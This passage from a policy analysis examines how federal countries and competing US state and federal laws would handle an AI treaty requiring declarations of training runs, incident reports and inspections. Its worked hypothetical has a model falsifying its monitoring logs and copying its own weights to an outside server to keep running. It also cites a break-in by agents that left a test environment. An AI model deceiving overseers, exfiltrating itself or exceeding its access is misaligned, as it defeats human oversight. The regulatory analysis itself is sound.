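The chemical system has the clearest chain of responsibility, and its warrant procedure deals with companies that refuse inspection, a problem any AI treaty would face. Its timetable would need to change for AI, because a plant cannot easily use five days to hide the equipment and waste from producing hundreds of tonnes of phosgene, but a developer could delete the records of a training run in minutes. An AI statute would need to require developers to keep logs and model files before any notice of inspection arrives, with penalties for destroying them.

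The limits on what chemical inspectors may see would cause more trouble in an AI treaty. The 1998 Act keeps them away from research data unless the convention requires access. Inspectors at a chemical plant still have plenty to check, including tanks, pipes and shipping records, but at an AI laboratory research data may be most of the evidence. The nuclear rules on "managed access" are a more useful starting point, because they protect secret information while still letting inspectors carry out their checks. AI inspectors might, for example, run an agreed test on a company's own computers and take away only the result.

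The OPCW can choose plants at random from a long list, so it seldom visits a typical company. An AI inspectorate would have a very short list and might return to the same few laboratories several times a year. Those companies would have more reason than a phosgene producer to challenge a warrant in court, and more money to do so.

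## How do other federal countries carry out treaties?

India's parliament can pass a law to carry out any treaty, and the central government can direct the states to comply with it. Belgium cannot ratify some treaties until its regional parliaments agree. Australia, Canada and Germany fall between these two. Treaty drafters have accommodated federations mainly through federal clauses, and the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention is unusually loose.

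To compare the five constitutions, suppose an AI treaty required each country to make developers declare training runs above 10^26 operations and to help foreign inspectors visit the data centres involved.

### India

Article 253 of the Indian constitution lets Parliament legislate for the whole country to implement "any treaty, agreement or convention with any other country or countries". This power extends to subjects the constitution otherwise reserves for the states, such as policing and public health. It also covers decisions made at international conferences, even if those decisions are not binding. Parliament relied on that wording to pass the Air Act of 1981, whose preamble cites the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm.

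Parliament could therefore require the declarations without asking any state. It could probably do so even without a treaty, because none of the lists mentions AI and Article 248 gives Parliament power over subjects that the lists leave out.

India differs most from the United States on the second half of the example, help for inspectors. Under Article 256, states must use their executive power to ensure compliance with Parliament's laws, and the central government may give them directions for that purpose. Article 258 lets Parliament impose duties on state officials, at the central government's expense. An order to forward incident reports, which California could probably resist under the anti-commandeering rule, would be routine in India. Under the Air Act, for example, state pollution boards do much of the work and must follow directions from a central board.

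Any such law must still respect the fundamental rights in the constitution. Using central power can also provoke political opposition. In 2012, the central government announced a national counter-terrorism centre but shelved it after several chief ministers, the heads of state governments, objected that it would interfere with their police.

### Australia

Section 51(xxix) of Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament power over "external affairs" but does not define the phrase. The High Court had to decide how far this power extended in the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983. Tasmania wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness that had joined the World Heritage List in December 1982. Australia had promised under the World Heritage Convention to protect such places, so the federal parliament passed a law to stop the dam. Tasmania argued that decisions about its land and rivers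 belonged to the state.

The court upheld the ban by four votes to three, though it struck down some other parts of the law. The majority held that Parliament may carry out a treaty obligation on any subject, including one that otherwise belongs to the states. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs, dissenting, feared that the federal government could then gain power over almost anything by finding a suitable treaty. American critics of *Missouri v. Holland* make the same objection. Power has shifted from the states to the federal government since 1983, but the states still run schools, hospitals and police forces, so Gibbs's fear looks overstated.

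Australia's High Court has limited Parliament's power to carry out treaties in two ways that would matter for AI. In a 1996 case about industrial relations, it required the treaty to be specific enough to direct a course of action, and the law to be "appropriate and adapted" to carrying it out. A promise to declare training runs above a stated size would easily be specific enough, but a promise to develop AI responsibly might not be. The court also stops Parliament from impairing the states' capacity to function as governments. An order that took over a state's police force to staff inspections would be at much greater risk of being struck down than a duty placed on a developer.

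Australia has also used this power in response to an international complaint. In 1994, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men breached the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Tasmania refused to repeal the ban, so the federal parliament passed a law the same year to protect consenting adults' private sexual conduct. Tasmania repealed the ban in 1997. If an AI treaty's inspectorate found a fault in one state's law, it would want the national government to be able to respond in the same way.

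Australia already has a single federal office for weapons treaties. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, part of the foreign ministry, handles both chemical declarations and nuclear safeguards.

### Canada

The Canadian government can sign a treaty on any subject, but the federal parliament cannot always carry it out. In 1935, Parliament passed three statutes on weekly rest, working hours and minimum wages to implement conventions of the International Labour Organization. Two years later, in the *Labour Conventions* case, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a British court that was then Canada's highest, struck down all three. It held that working conditions were a provincial matter and that signing a treaty did not change that.

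The constitution does let Parliament carry out treaties that Britain made on behalf of its Empire. That power did not apply to the labour conventions because Canada had joined them in its own right. Independence therefore left Parliament with less power to carry out Canada's own treaties than those Britain had made for the Empire. Canadian judges have occasionally suggested reconsidering the decision, but it still stands.

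For the AI example, Ottawa would have to rely on one of its ordinary powers. Three look promising:

- **Criminal law.** Parliament may prohibit and punish conduct in order to protect the public. In 1997, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal controls on toxic chemicals on this basis. A ban on undeclared training runs would fit well, but detailed licensing of laboratories might not, because in 2010 the court struck down much of a federal law that regulated fertility treatment and research.
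- **Trade and commerce.** The court rejected a single national securities regulator in 2011. In 2018, it accepted a narrower plan for a federal law to manage risks to the whole financial system and collect data across the country. Compulsory AI declarations look more like the second plan.
- **National concern.** Parliament may legislate on a distinct national problem that the provinces cannot handle alone. In 2021, the court used this doctrine to uphold a minimum national carbon price by six votes to three, partly because one province's refusal to act would harm the others. A province that let a developer train a dangerous model unchecked could do similar harm.

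The carbon judgment also confirmed that Parliament has no separate power to implement treaties, although a treaty can help show that a problem goes beyond any one province. So Ottawa could probably require the declarations, but it would have to defend the law on its subject matter rather than on the treaty. No court has tested this for AI. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which relied on interprovincial and international trade, lapsed in January 2025.

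A treaty about the use of AI in hospitals, schools, workplaces and consumer contracts would soon reach subjects that fall under provincial powers. Canada has sometimes handled such subjects by joining a treaty one province at a time. The 1980 Hague convention on child abduction lets a country with several legal systems apply it to only some of its territory, and Canada extended it to each province as that province became ready. This gradual approach is tolerable for child abduction, but under an AI treaty it would let developers move to provinces where the treaty did not yet apply.

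### Germany

Germany's federal parliament makes most economic law, and the sixteen states, or Länder, administer most of it. Article 32 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, puts the federation in charge of foreign relations but also lets the Länder make treaties on subjects they legislate about, with the federal government's consent. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the federation may make treaties on those subjects too.

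In March 1957, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's 1933 treaty with the Vatican was still in force, but that the federation could not make Lower Saxony follow the treaty's rules on schools. Germany could therefore owe another party something that its central government had no power to deliver.

Germany's federal government and its states, the Länder, reached a compromise on treaties in November 1957, called the Lindau Agreement. If a treaty touches matters on which only the Länder may legislate, the federal government seeks their consent before the treaty becomes binding. A permanent commission of Länder representatives examines drafts early, and in practice every Land has to agree. Some scholars doubt that the agreement is legally binding, but governments have followed it for nearly seventy years. It slows treaties down but keeps Germany from making commitments it cannot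 carry out.

Declarations from AI companies would fall under economic law, so the federation could require them on its own. The Lindau procedure would matter more if the treaty also restricted university research, since universities are Länder institutions, or if it set rules on schools, broadcasting or local policing.

In Germany, the states (Länder) normally administer federal laws, but the federation can create its own agency for a subject on which it may legislate. It has done so for chemical weapons, where a federal export-control office collects declarations and accompanies inspectors. In a few fields, the federation can also give the states binding instructions. In 1990, the constitutional court held that North Rhine-Westphalia had to follow a federal instruction about licensing the Kalkar nuclear reactor, even though the state's government disagreed.

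#### Who supervises AI in Germany?

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member country, lets a country divide supervision among several authorities but requires it to name one as the single point of contact. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. In February 2026 the federal cabinet approved a bill that would give the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. Existing product-safety authorities, many of them Länder offices, would keep responsibility for AI built into products such as machinery and toys, and the financial regulator would cover AI in banking and insurance. Parliament was free to amend the bill, so the final division of work may differ.

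Under the AI Act, only the European Commission, not the agency or the Länder, supervises the most powerful models themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers. A developer in Munich would answer mainly to the Commission for its frontier model and to German offices for many of the products that use it.

An AI treaty could use this by accepting the EU itself as a party. Nuclear safeguards are a good precedent. The European Commission collects nuclear material accounts from operators in Germany, Belgium and other member countries, and deals with the International Atomic Energy Agency alongside their governments. The German problem of sharing work with the Länder would then be fairly small, though inspectors would have to deal with two, and sometimes three, levels of government above the laboratory.

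### Belgium

Belgium gives its units more power over treaties than the other four countries do. Its three regions deal mainly with economic and territorial matters, and its three language communities deal with matters such as education and culture. Under Article 167 of the constitution, each may make treaties on the subjects it controls. If a treaty is "mixed", meaning that it covers both federal and regional or community subjects, the federal parliament and every regional or community parliament concerned must assent before Belgium ratifies it.

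In October 2016, Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region of about 3.6 million people, refused to let the federal government sign a trade agreement between the EU and Canada. Every other EU member was ready to sign. The Belgian governments settled their differences after nearly two weeks, and the signing took place three days late.

In Belgium, a duty to declare training runs might be purely federal, or fall to the EU. But the regions issue building and environmental permits for data centres, have their own research policies and have controlled most arms-export licences since 2003. A treaty that touched those matters would probably be mixed. Once every parliament has agreed to a mixed treaty, each government has to carry out its own part. They often sign cooperation agreements to divide the work.

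Belgium's federal government can temporarily take over a region's task if the region causes the country to breach an international obligation. It must generally wait until an international or European court has ruled against Belgium. An inspectorate's complaint about a Walloon data centre would not normally be enough, because an inspectorate is not a court.

### Treaties that make no exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no federal clause, and Article XXII forbids reservations to its main text. The United States and all five of the countries above joined it anyway. The subject made this easier, because central governments usually control weapons, serious crime and foreign trade, so they had little to ask of their states.

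Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights goes further, extending the treaty to all parts of federal countries "without any limitations or exceptions". This adds little to the general rule that a country's domestic law doesn't excuse it from carrying out a treaty, but it rules out any argument that the negotiators meant to make an exception for federal countries.

Some older treaties make allowances for federations. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 automatically splits a federal country's duties. Where the central legislature has power, the country has the same duties as any other party. Where only the states can act, the central government need only inform them of the provisions and recommend that they adopt them. The clause therefore helps mainly countries whose central governments have limited power. It gave Australia no relief in the Tasmanian Dam case,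 because the High Court found that the federal parliament had the power to legislate.

### Article 41 of the cybercrime convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, took a narrower approach in its Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. Chapter II requires each party to criminalise hacking and similar conduct and to let its police secure electronic evidence. Chapter III requires parties to help one another with investigations and extradition.

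Article 41 lets a federal country reserve the right to carry out Chapter II in line with its own division of powers, but the reservation does not apply to Chapter III. If a suspect or evidence is in an American state, the United States must cooperate even if that state's law does not treat the conduct as a crime. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says that a country may not use the reservation to "exclude or substantially diminish" its Chapter II duties and must still have a "broad and effective law enforcement capability". The drafters agreed that the clause would lead only to "minor variations".

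In the report's American example, someone who breaks into a computer through the internet commits a federal crime, because the internet connects the act to interstate or foreign commerce. If the attacker breaks in, in person, to a computer that has no outside connection, only state law may apply, and a particular state might not have made the attack a crime. *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* describes this as a "narrow category of conduct" that, without the reservation, the United States would have had to criminalise.

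The United States ratified the convention in September 2006 and reserved the right to carry out Chapter II "in a manner consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism", according to the text that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces. The wording resembles that of the American reservation to the health regulations, but this treaty limits what the reservation can excuse. The same document names one office in the Justice Department to handle requests for legal assistance and another, with 40 lawyers, to answer urgent requests at any hour, so other parties never have to work out which state to contact.

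Article 41 also requires a federal country that wants to accede and use the clause to submit a draft statement first, so that existing parties can judge how using the clause would affect the country's compliance.

### Article 33 of the AI convention

The Council of Europe wrote a much looser clause for its AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 33 (Council of Europe, 2024) lets a federal country reserve the right to take on obligations "consistent with its fundamental principles" for dividing power between the centre and the states. The only condition is that the convention "shall apply to the central government".

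Where the states control a matter and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If the states do nothing, the federal government has still met its obligations under Article 33. Article 34 forbids every other reservation, so a country cannot use Article 33 to exclude, for example, its police or its largest companies simply because it wants to.

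Article 33 of the AI treaty lacks several safeguards found in the cybercrime convention. It may affect any obligation in the treaty, while Article 41 of the cybercrime convention affects only one chapter. Article 33 also does not forbid a country to reduce its duties substantially, it does not expressly protect cooperation between parties, and no country has to show the others a draft. The Council of Europe's explanatory report repeats much of the earlier one, including the aim of attracting as many countries as possible, but it describes the expected differences as "some variations in coverage", where the older report described them as minor.

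The difference comes partly from the subject matter. The cybercrime convention deals mostly with criminal law, much of which the American federal government can write. The AI convention covers every public authority that uses AI, including a state's schools, courts and welfare offices. Congress cannot order California to pass a law about the software its state agencies use, and Canada's federal government would have similar trouble with Ontario's hospitals. Because of such limits, a federation with a strict division of powers could hardly promise full coverage honestly.

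The looseness would do less harm in this convention than in one with inspectors, because this convention already demands little from frontier developers. It excludes national defence and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each party may choose between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act.

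Article 26 of the convention requires "one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance, so a country does not need a single national authority either. The mechanisms must have independence, expertise and enough money. If a country has several, it must help them cooperate where practicable. The United States could name a federal office and invite California's and New York's offices to work with it, without putting any of them in charge of the others.

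### Who has joined?

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Cybercrime convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1993 | November 2001 | September 2024 |
| Federal clause | None | Optional reservation to the chapter on domestic law | Optional reservation to any obligation |
| What a federal country must still do | Everything | Cooperate fully and keep broad, effective law enforcement | Apply the convention to its central government; inform and encourage its states |
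| Ratifications and accessions | 193 | 84 by late October 2026 | 1 by late October 2026, from 21 signatories |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since April 1997 | Yes, since July 2004 | No |

The figure for cybercrime starts from the 82 parties listed as of 2 June in the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* adds Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October. The convention will take effect for both early in 2027.

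The AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). That ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed the EU as the only party to have ratified. At least three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention could not take effect before February 2027 even if four more countries had ratified the next day.

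The federal signatories include Canada, Switzerland and the United States. None of them has used Article 33, but each can still do so when it ratifies. Australia helped to draft the convention but has not signed it. India took no part in the drafting and would need an invitation to join, which the Council can issue only once the convention is in force. No EU member, including Germany and Belgium, has signed separately. Because the EU signed, Belgium has so far not had to hold a vote in each of its parliaments.

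Federalism explains little of the delay, since most of the signatories are not federations. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives two broader reasons. Signing a treaty is easier than getting it through ministries and a parliament, and entry into force would create a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how countries carry it out. Meanwhile, governments get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty. The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal.

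### Should an AI treaty have a federal clause?

The usual argument for a federal clause is that it brings in countries that would otherwise stay out. A government that takes its promises seriously will not ratify a treaty it lacks the power to carry out, and an AI treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers. A reservation also tells the other parties in advance where the gaps are likely to be. Without one, a federation may join anyway and leave the other parties to discover the gaps when it breaches the treaty.

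The evidence for this argument is modest. The United States joined the cybercrime convention with a reservation, but nobody can show that the Senate would have refused consent without it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no federal clause, yet it attracted more than twice as many parties. India is not listed in the Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime*, even though the convention has a federal clause, which India would hardly need. India usually objects that it had no part in writing the convention. Whether countries join a treaty seems to depend much more on its subject and the politics than on a federal clause.

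The case against a federal clause is stronger for a treaty with inspectors. Suppose a federal country joined one under wording like Article 33, and a state with a large data centre refused to cooperate. The federal government could write to the state recommending that it admit the inspectors, then tell the other parties that the constitution allowed it to do no more. Developers would have a reason to build in that state. Other countries could reasonably suspect that the refusal suited the federal government, and they could not easily check its claim about its own constitution. The AI convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose.

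Countries without states would also get worse terms. France would have to make every declaration in full, while a federation could limit its declarations to what its central government controlled. Negotiators might accept this for schools and hospitals, where a gap in the treaty's coverage mostly affects the country's own residents. They would be less likely to accept it for an AI model that could cause harm abroad.

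Supporters can fairly answer that a clause could be based on Article 41 instead of Article 33. It could allow variation in all but the duties that inspectors depend on, such as declaring training runs, reporting incidents and admitting visitors. The cybercrime convention protects cooperation between parties in roughly this way. The clause could also require each federal country to list its gaps when it joined and to report regularly on closing them.

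The six federations would give up little by accepting a clause that narrow. Central governments in India and Australia could carry out the core duties alone, and those in Canada and the United States probably could. In Germany and Belgium, the EU already supervises the most powerful models. Congress can probably regulate every large developer in the country without any state's help, so an American delegation that asked for a clause as broad as Article 33 would have to explain why it was needed.

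## Who would answer to treaty inspectors under each division of power?

The United States would have to answer to inspectors under every division of power, because the treaty would bind the country and not its states. Whether federal officials could answer well would depend on domestic law. Of the four arrangements compared here, only a federal statute written for the treaty would let a single office both find out what had happened and let inspectors into a data centre. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials much better incident reports than they get now, but it would not give them a list of training runs or the right to enter a data centre.

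### The request

Suppose an AI treaty without a federal clause is in force. Each country must declare training runs above 10^26 operations, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and admit inspectors. A large developer based in San Francisco is training a model in Texas, in a data centre rented from another company. The developer also does business in New York, so it reports to both Cal OES and DIGIT. Texas has no reporting law for frontier developers.

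At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 1 June 2027, the developer discovers that the model has been falsifying the logs its engineers use to monitor it. In this example, that counts as a critical safety incident under both states' laws. On Monday 7 June, the inspectorate writes to the State Department to ask when the Texas run began, how much computing it has used and whether anything has gone wrong. It also asks to send a team.

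### State laws only, as today

The State Department would have to start by calling state offices. Cal OES and DIGIT both receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of models, but neither has a list of training runs or data centres. New York's DIGIT is the better office to call first, because it may share both kinds of document and its register lists a contact person at the company.

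DIGIT may also be the only office that knows about the falsified logs. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline passed on Friday 4 June, so DIGIT should have a report. California's 15-day deadline is Wednesday 16 June, so Cal OES may not have one yet. Both offices' records would be correct under their own state's law, but no one has the job of reconciling them, so a federal official who called only Cal OES would tell the inspectorate that nothing had gone wrong.

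The quarterly summaries would help little with the inspectorate's other questions. If the run began on 1 April, the summary for that quarter would be due on 30 July, 120 days later, under New York's guidance. Even then, a summary about the internal use of models might not cover one still in training.

No federal official could demand the missing facts under a law about AI. President Joe Biden claimed such a power in an October 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in an emergency, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could try again, though a developer would probably argue in court that the Act does not authorize such a requirement. California's Attorney General could issue a subpoena if he suspected a breach of state law, but a question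 from a foreign inspectorate is not evidence of a breach.

Inspectors could enter the data centre in Texas only if both the developer and the building's owner agreed, because Californian officials have no authority there and Texan officials have no frontier AI law to enforce.

The United States would already be in breach of the treaty, because the deadline for reporting the incident passed on 4 June, but perhaps nobody would have broken US law.

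Treaty inspectors could soon have another state office to call. Utah's failed bill would have sent incident reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. Keith reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

### Ceiling preemption, as in the July bill

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident report. Once the reporting channel is open, the Under Secretary should know about the falsified logs by 4 June. The bill does not provide the legal authority he or she would need to tell a foreign body about them.

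The Under Secretary could not tell inspectors when the training run began. The U.S. House text makes large developers list every office they maintain in the United States, but not the data centres they use or the models they are training. Section 9 would probably also stop California from requiring those details, because it covers what a developer tells a state about a model's training if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. The states would then lose a power over training runs that no federal office had gained, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions that the federal system takes over. A state could perhaps still collect figures for another purpose, such as planning its electricity grid.

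Once the Under Secretary's office had licensed a verification organisation to do the work, it could order an extra assessment of a very large developer and read the unredacted findings. It would have no such power over a developer that was merely large.

The assessor could enter the Texas building, but foreign inspectors could not. The bill lets an assessor subcontract part of its work to a specialist organisation, which could conceivably be an inspectorate's own laboratory. But the laboratory would work under the bill's confidentiality rules, and its findings would go to the developer and the Commerce Department, not to the treaty's members.

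State and federal records would rarely differ, because attorneys general who opted in would receive copies of the federal reports. But nobody would have a separate record to check those reports against, whereas in the state-only example, New York's report exposes the gap in California's file.

The Under Secretary would be the obvious official to blame at home for a late declaration. A court could also fine the developer if it had missed its own deadline.

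### Floor preemption

Under Trahan's November outline, the Under Secretary would still get much the same federal reports, and California could require more. The idea has some Republican support. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming argued in Semafor's *Debatable* for a national base standard that lets states go further.

California could then create the missing register of training runs. Federal officials would have to ask the state for the answer to the inspectorate's first question. State and federal officials together would know more than under ceiling preemption, but the official who had to reply to the inspectorate might not.

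California could also require a San Francisco company to admit an independent verifier wherever its servers were, subject to the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. This requirement would not give California officials or treaty inspectors the right to enter a building in Texas.

State and federal records are most likely to differ here, since both levels of government would keep current files under different definitions. If California adopted the broader definition of loss of control that Newsom has asked for, it might record an incident that the developer had never reported to Commerce. Congress could reduce confusion by making the federal record the country's official declaration and requiring the developer to explain any difference from what it told a state. The developer is the right party to ask because it wrote both reports, and ordering a company rather than a state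 avoids the anti-commandeering rule.

The Under Secretary would again be the obvious official to answer for a late declaration, but could fairly complain if California officials had held the information all along.

### A treaty statute beside state safety law

The last option copies how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles safeguards at state-licensed sites. Congress would create a national authority, require developers to declare large training runs directly to it, and leave the state laws in place. The statute would bind both the owner of the data centre and the developer that rents it.

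The authority would already know when the Texas run began. It could order the developer to supply the current computing figure and the logs. If the developer or its landlord refused to admit the inspectors, the authority could ask a federal judge for a warrant and send its own staff to escort the inspectors. The inspectorate and any treaty partner with a complaint would have one office to write to.

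Cal OES and DIGIT would keep receiving safety reports. If their files differed from the authority's, the authority would ask the developer to explain, as under floor preemption. If the declaration was late, the developer's filing time would show whether the developer or the authority had caused the delay.

Congress would still have to override state law in some cases. Suppose California gained its proposed power to order shutdowns and used it the day before inspectors arrived to watch the run. The company could not both obey the order and keep the run going for the inspectors. A state might also require a company to publish something that the treaty kept secret. The statute would need a narrow clause setting aside any state requirement that a company could not meet while complying with the treaty. In an emergency, the state's order should probably take precedence, provided that the company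 preserved the logs and the model for the inspectors.

The main drawback is duplication, since the same engineers might explain the falsified logs to Californian officials on Wednesday and to the national authority on Thursday. That seems tolerable for a handful of very large companies.

| Function | State laws only | Ceiling preemption | Floor preemption | Treaty statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect declarations | Cal OES and DIGIT receive incident reports; nobody lists training runs | Under Secretary receives incident reports; nobody lists training runs | Same federal reports; a state may list training runs | National authority receives both |
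| Compel firms | A state attorney general who suspects an offence | Under Secretary, through assessors of very large developers | Same, plus any stricter state powers | National authority |
| Admit inspectors | Developer and landlord, if both consent | Same | Same | National authority, with a warrant if needed |
| Protect what firms hand over | Separate state secrecy rules; none written for an inspectorate | Federal limits on access; no authority to send reports abroad | Federal and state rules side by side | One federal rule that covers the inspectorate; state rules for state files |
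| Answer for breaches | The United States, with no responsible office at home | The United States, probably through the Under Secretary | Same, but the answer may depend on state files | The United States, through the national authority |

### Twelve days late with no law broken

The developer discovers the falsified logs at 9 a.m. on 1 June, so the treaty requires the United States to report them by 9 a.m. on 4 June. California gives the developer until 16 June. If the United States learned of the logs only through the developer's report to California, it could miss the treaty deadline by 12 days even though the developer had obeyed the law. This assumes that Cal OES forwards the report immediately, but SB 53 sets no deadline for forwarding.

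The delay could be longer if the treaty and state deadlines ran from different starting points. New York's deadline runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's runs from discovery. Suppose the treaty used New York's starting point, and the developer had good reason to suspect tampering on 1 June but confirmed it only on 11 June. If a court read "discovery" as confirmation, California's report would be due on 26 June, 22 days after the treaty's deadline.

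Copying the treaty's 72 hours into domestic law would not fully solve the problem, because New York's deadline and the FRONTIER Act's could both expire at the same moment as the treaty's. If that moment were 9:00 a.m., an official who received a report at 8:59 would have one minute to read it, decide what the country could disclose and notify the inspectorate.

The domestic deadline therefore has to be shorter than the treaty's. California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline, if federal law did not preempt it, would leave 24 hours for the government to do its part. A treaty statute could set 48 hours for the developer and 24 for the national authority.

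The changeover to ceiling preemption would be even riskier. If Congress enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, state duties would probably end immediately, but the federal reporting channel might not open until 28 August, 88 days after the developer found the falsified logs.

### One event, counted zero to four times

In a larger version of this event, the same model copies its own weights to an outside server during a structured test of its hacking ability, keeps running there and falsifies the logs to hide what it did. Nobody is injured, and the developer's lawyers are unsure whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

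Another federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes models still in training.

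| How someone counts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, if the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk | 0 | Copied weights and loss of control need an injury |
| State laws, if it did | 1 | The deception counts |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 event, of up to 3 kinds | Copied weights, loss of control and perhaps deception |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably 0 | It began in a structured test, with a model not yet on sale |
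| Adding up state offices' files | Up to 4 | Cal OES, DIGIT and, if the developer also operates in Illinois, two offices there each hold a report |

The Hugging Face break-in shows that this is a practical problem. Cal OES did not count it, but it very likely would have counted under the FRONTIER Act. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, yet the bill might not have covered it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test and that it had not released the model. The first argument is disputable, since the agents had left the test environment by the time they attacked another company.

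Comparing national totals could mislead a treaty partner. A country that reported four incidents might have counted a single incident four times, while a country that reported none might have had one that its definition excluded. Yearly summaries would not resolve this, because California must anonymise the information in its summaries, so an outsider could not tell whether two entries described the same event.

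The treaty could avoid much of this by counting events instead of reports. The developer would number each event in its first report and use that number in every later filing. The categories would then describe the event, so copied weights, loss of control and deception could all appear under one number. Countries would still have to agree on which events to report. The FRONTIER Act's definition is a better starting point than the states' because it does not require an injury.

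### Tools for joining the levels

The clauses that let state offices accept a federal incident report in place of their own need no preemption, but each state judges the federal rule for itself. Illinois, which requires audits, might refuse a report that California and New York accepted. This would be only a minor problem for a treaty, because the developer would have to file a second report with the state but the federal government would still receive its own.

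The FRONTIER Act would send copies of reports the other way, from the federal office to state attorneys general who opt in. Texas could gain the most, since it hosts the data centre in the example but receives no reports. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won its attorney general's office in November, which may make an opt-in more likely. Developers could object that dozens of offices with the power to sue them would hold their most sensitive reports. They might write more guardedly, and one careless office could leak the reports. Congress could limit the copies to states with a real connection to the developer and let a state name its emergency office as the recipient. The national authority would gain no new information, since it would hold the originals, but the copies would give states a reason to accept a federal system.

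Delegation by agreement would let a federal authority hand some work to a willing state. In this example, California could question the engineers in San Francisco but could not enter the building in Texas, where no state office supervises frontier developers. A state could also hand the work back during a dispute with the inspectorate.

Those are reasons to delegate narrowly. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how Congress replaced state rules on nutrition labels with tough federal ones that states could enforce but not change. Congress could treat declarations of training runs the same way. California's Attorney General could sue a local company for filing a declaration late, while the national authority kept the records and handled inspection visits.

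A duty to file a single report that goes to every relevant office would help a treaty most. The June draft of the federal bill came fairly close. According to Tech Times, it would have required large developers to report incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days. A shared system would also help within the federal government, where the two pending bills would send incident reports to different departments.

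The best argument against a shared system is security, because an intruder could read every developer's account of its own weaknesses. To reduce that risk, the national authority could hold the full report, while state offices received only notice of the event and whatever their own laws required. Companies might also complain that every filing would have to meet the shortest deadline and use the broadest definition, though a company that operates in all three states already has to meet the shortest deadline. Congress could not order the states to join, but their laws already allow them to do so for incident reports.

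### Does preemption help a treaty?

Preemption would remove some difficulties. With one definition and one deadline, two offices could not give different accounts of 1 June, and no state could shut down a model while inspectors were on their way. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the case for federal rules is strongest in model development, because the industry is national and the federal government is building expertise in it. Fiefia would also give Washington responsibility for catastrophic risks, but would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

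But the benefit in the example comes from the federal duty on the developer, which does not depend on preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has seldom preempted state law on a new technology without replacing it with a federal rule. The federal rule can still be much weaker than the state law, as they say happened when a federal standard replaced Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food.

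A rule also needs an office that can apply it. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary but includes no money for staff. Its fees would cover only the developers' register, so funding for the people who read incident reports would depend on yearly decisions in Congress. Federal officials have some experience to build on. Days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the draft would have given a basis in law to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Voluntary reviews can train good staff, but developers with something to hide can decline them.

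In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". The July bill preempts fewer subjects, which answers part of that criticism. The worst outcome for a treaty would be if the state duties were preempted and nobody in Commerce was reading the reports. Today a diplomat could at least call DIGIT and learn about the falsified logs. In that case, the United States might learn of the incident from the inspectorate.

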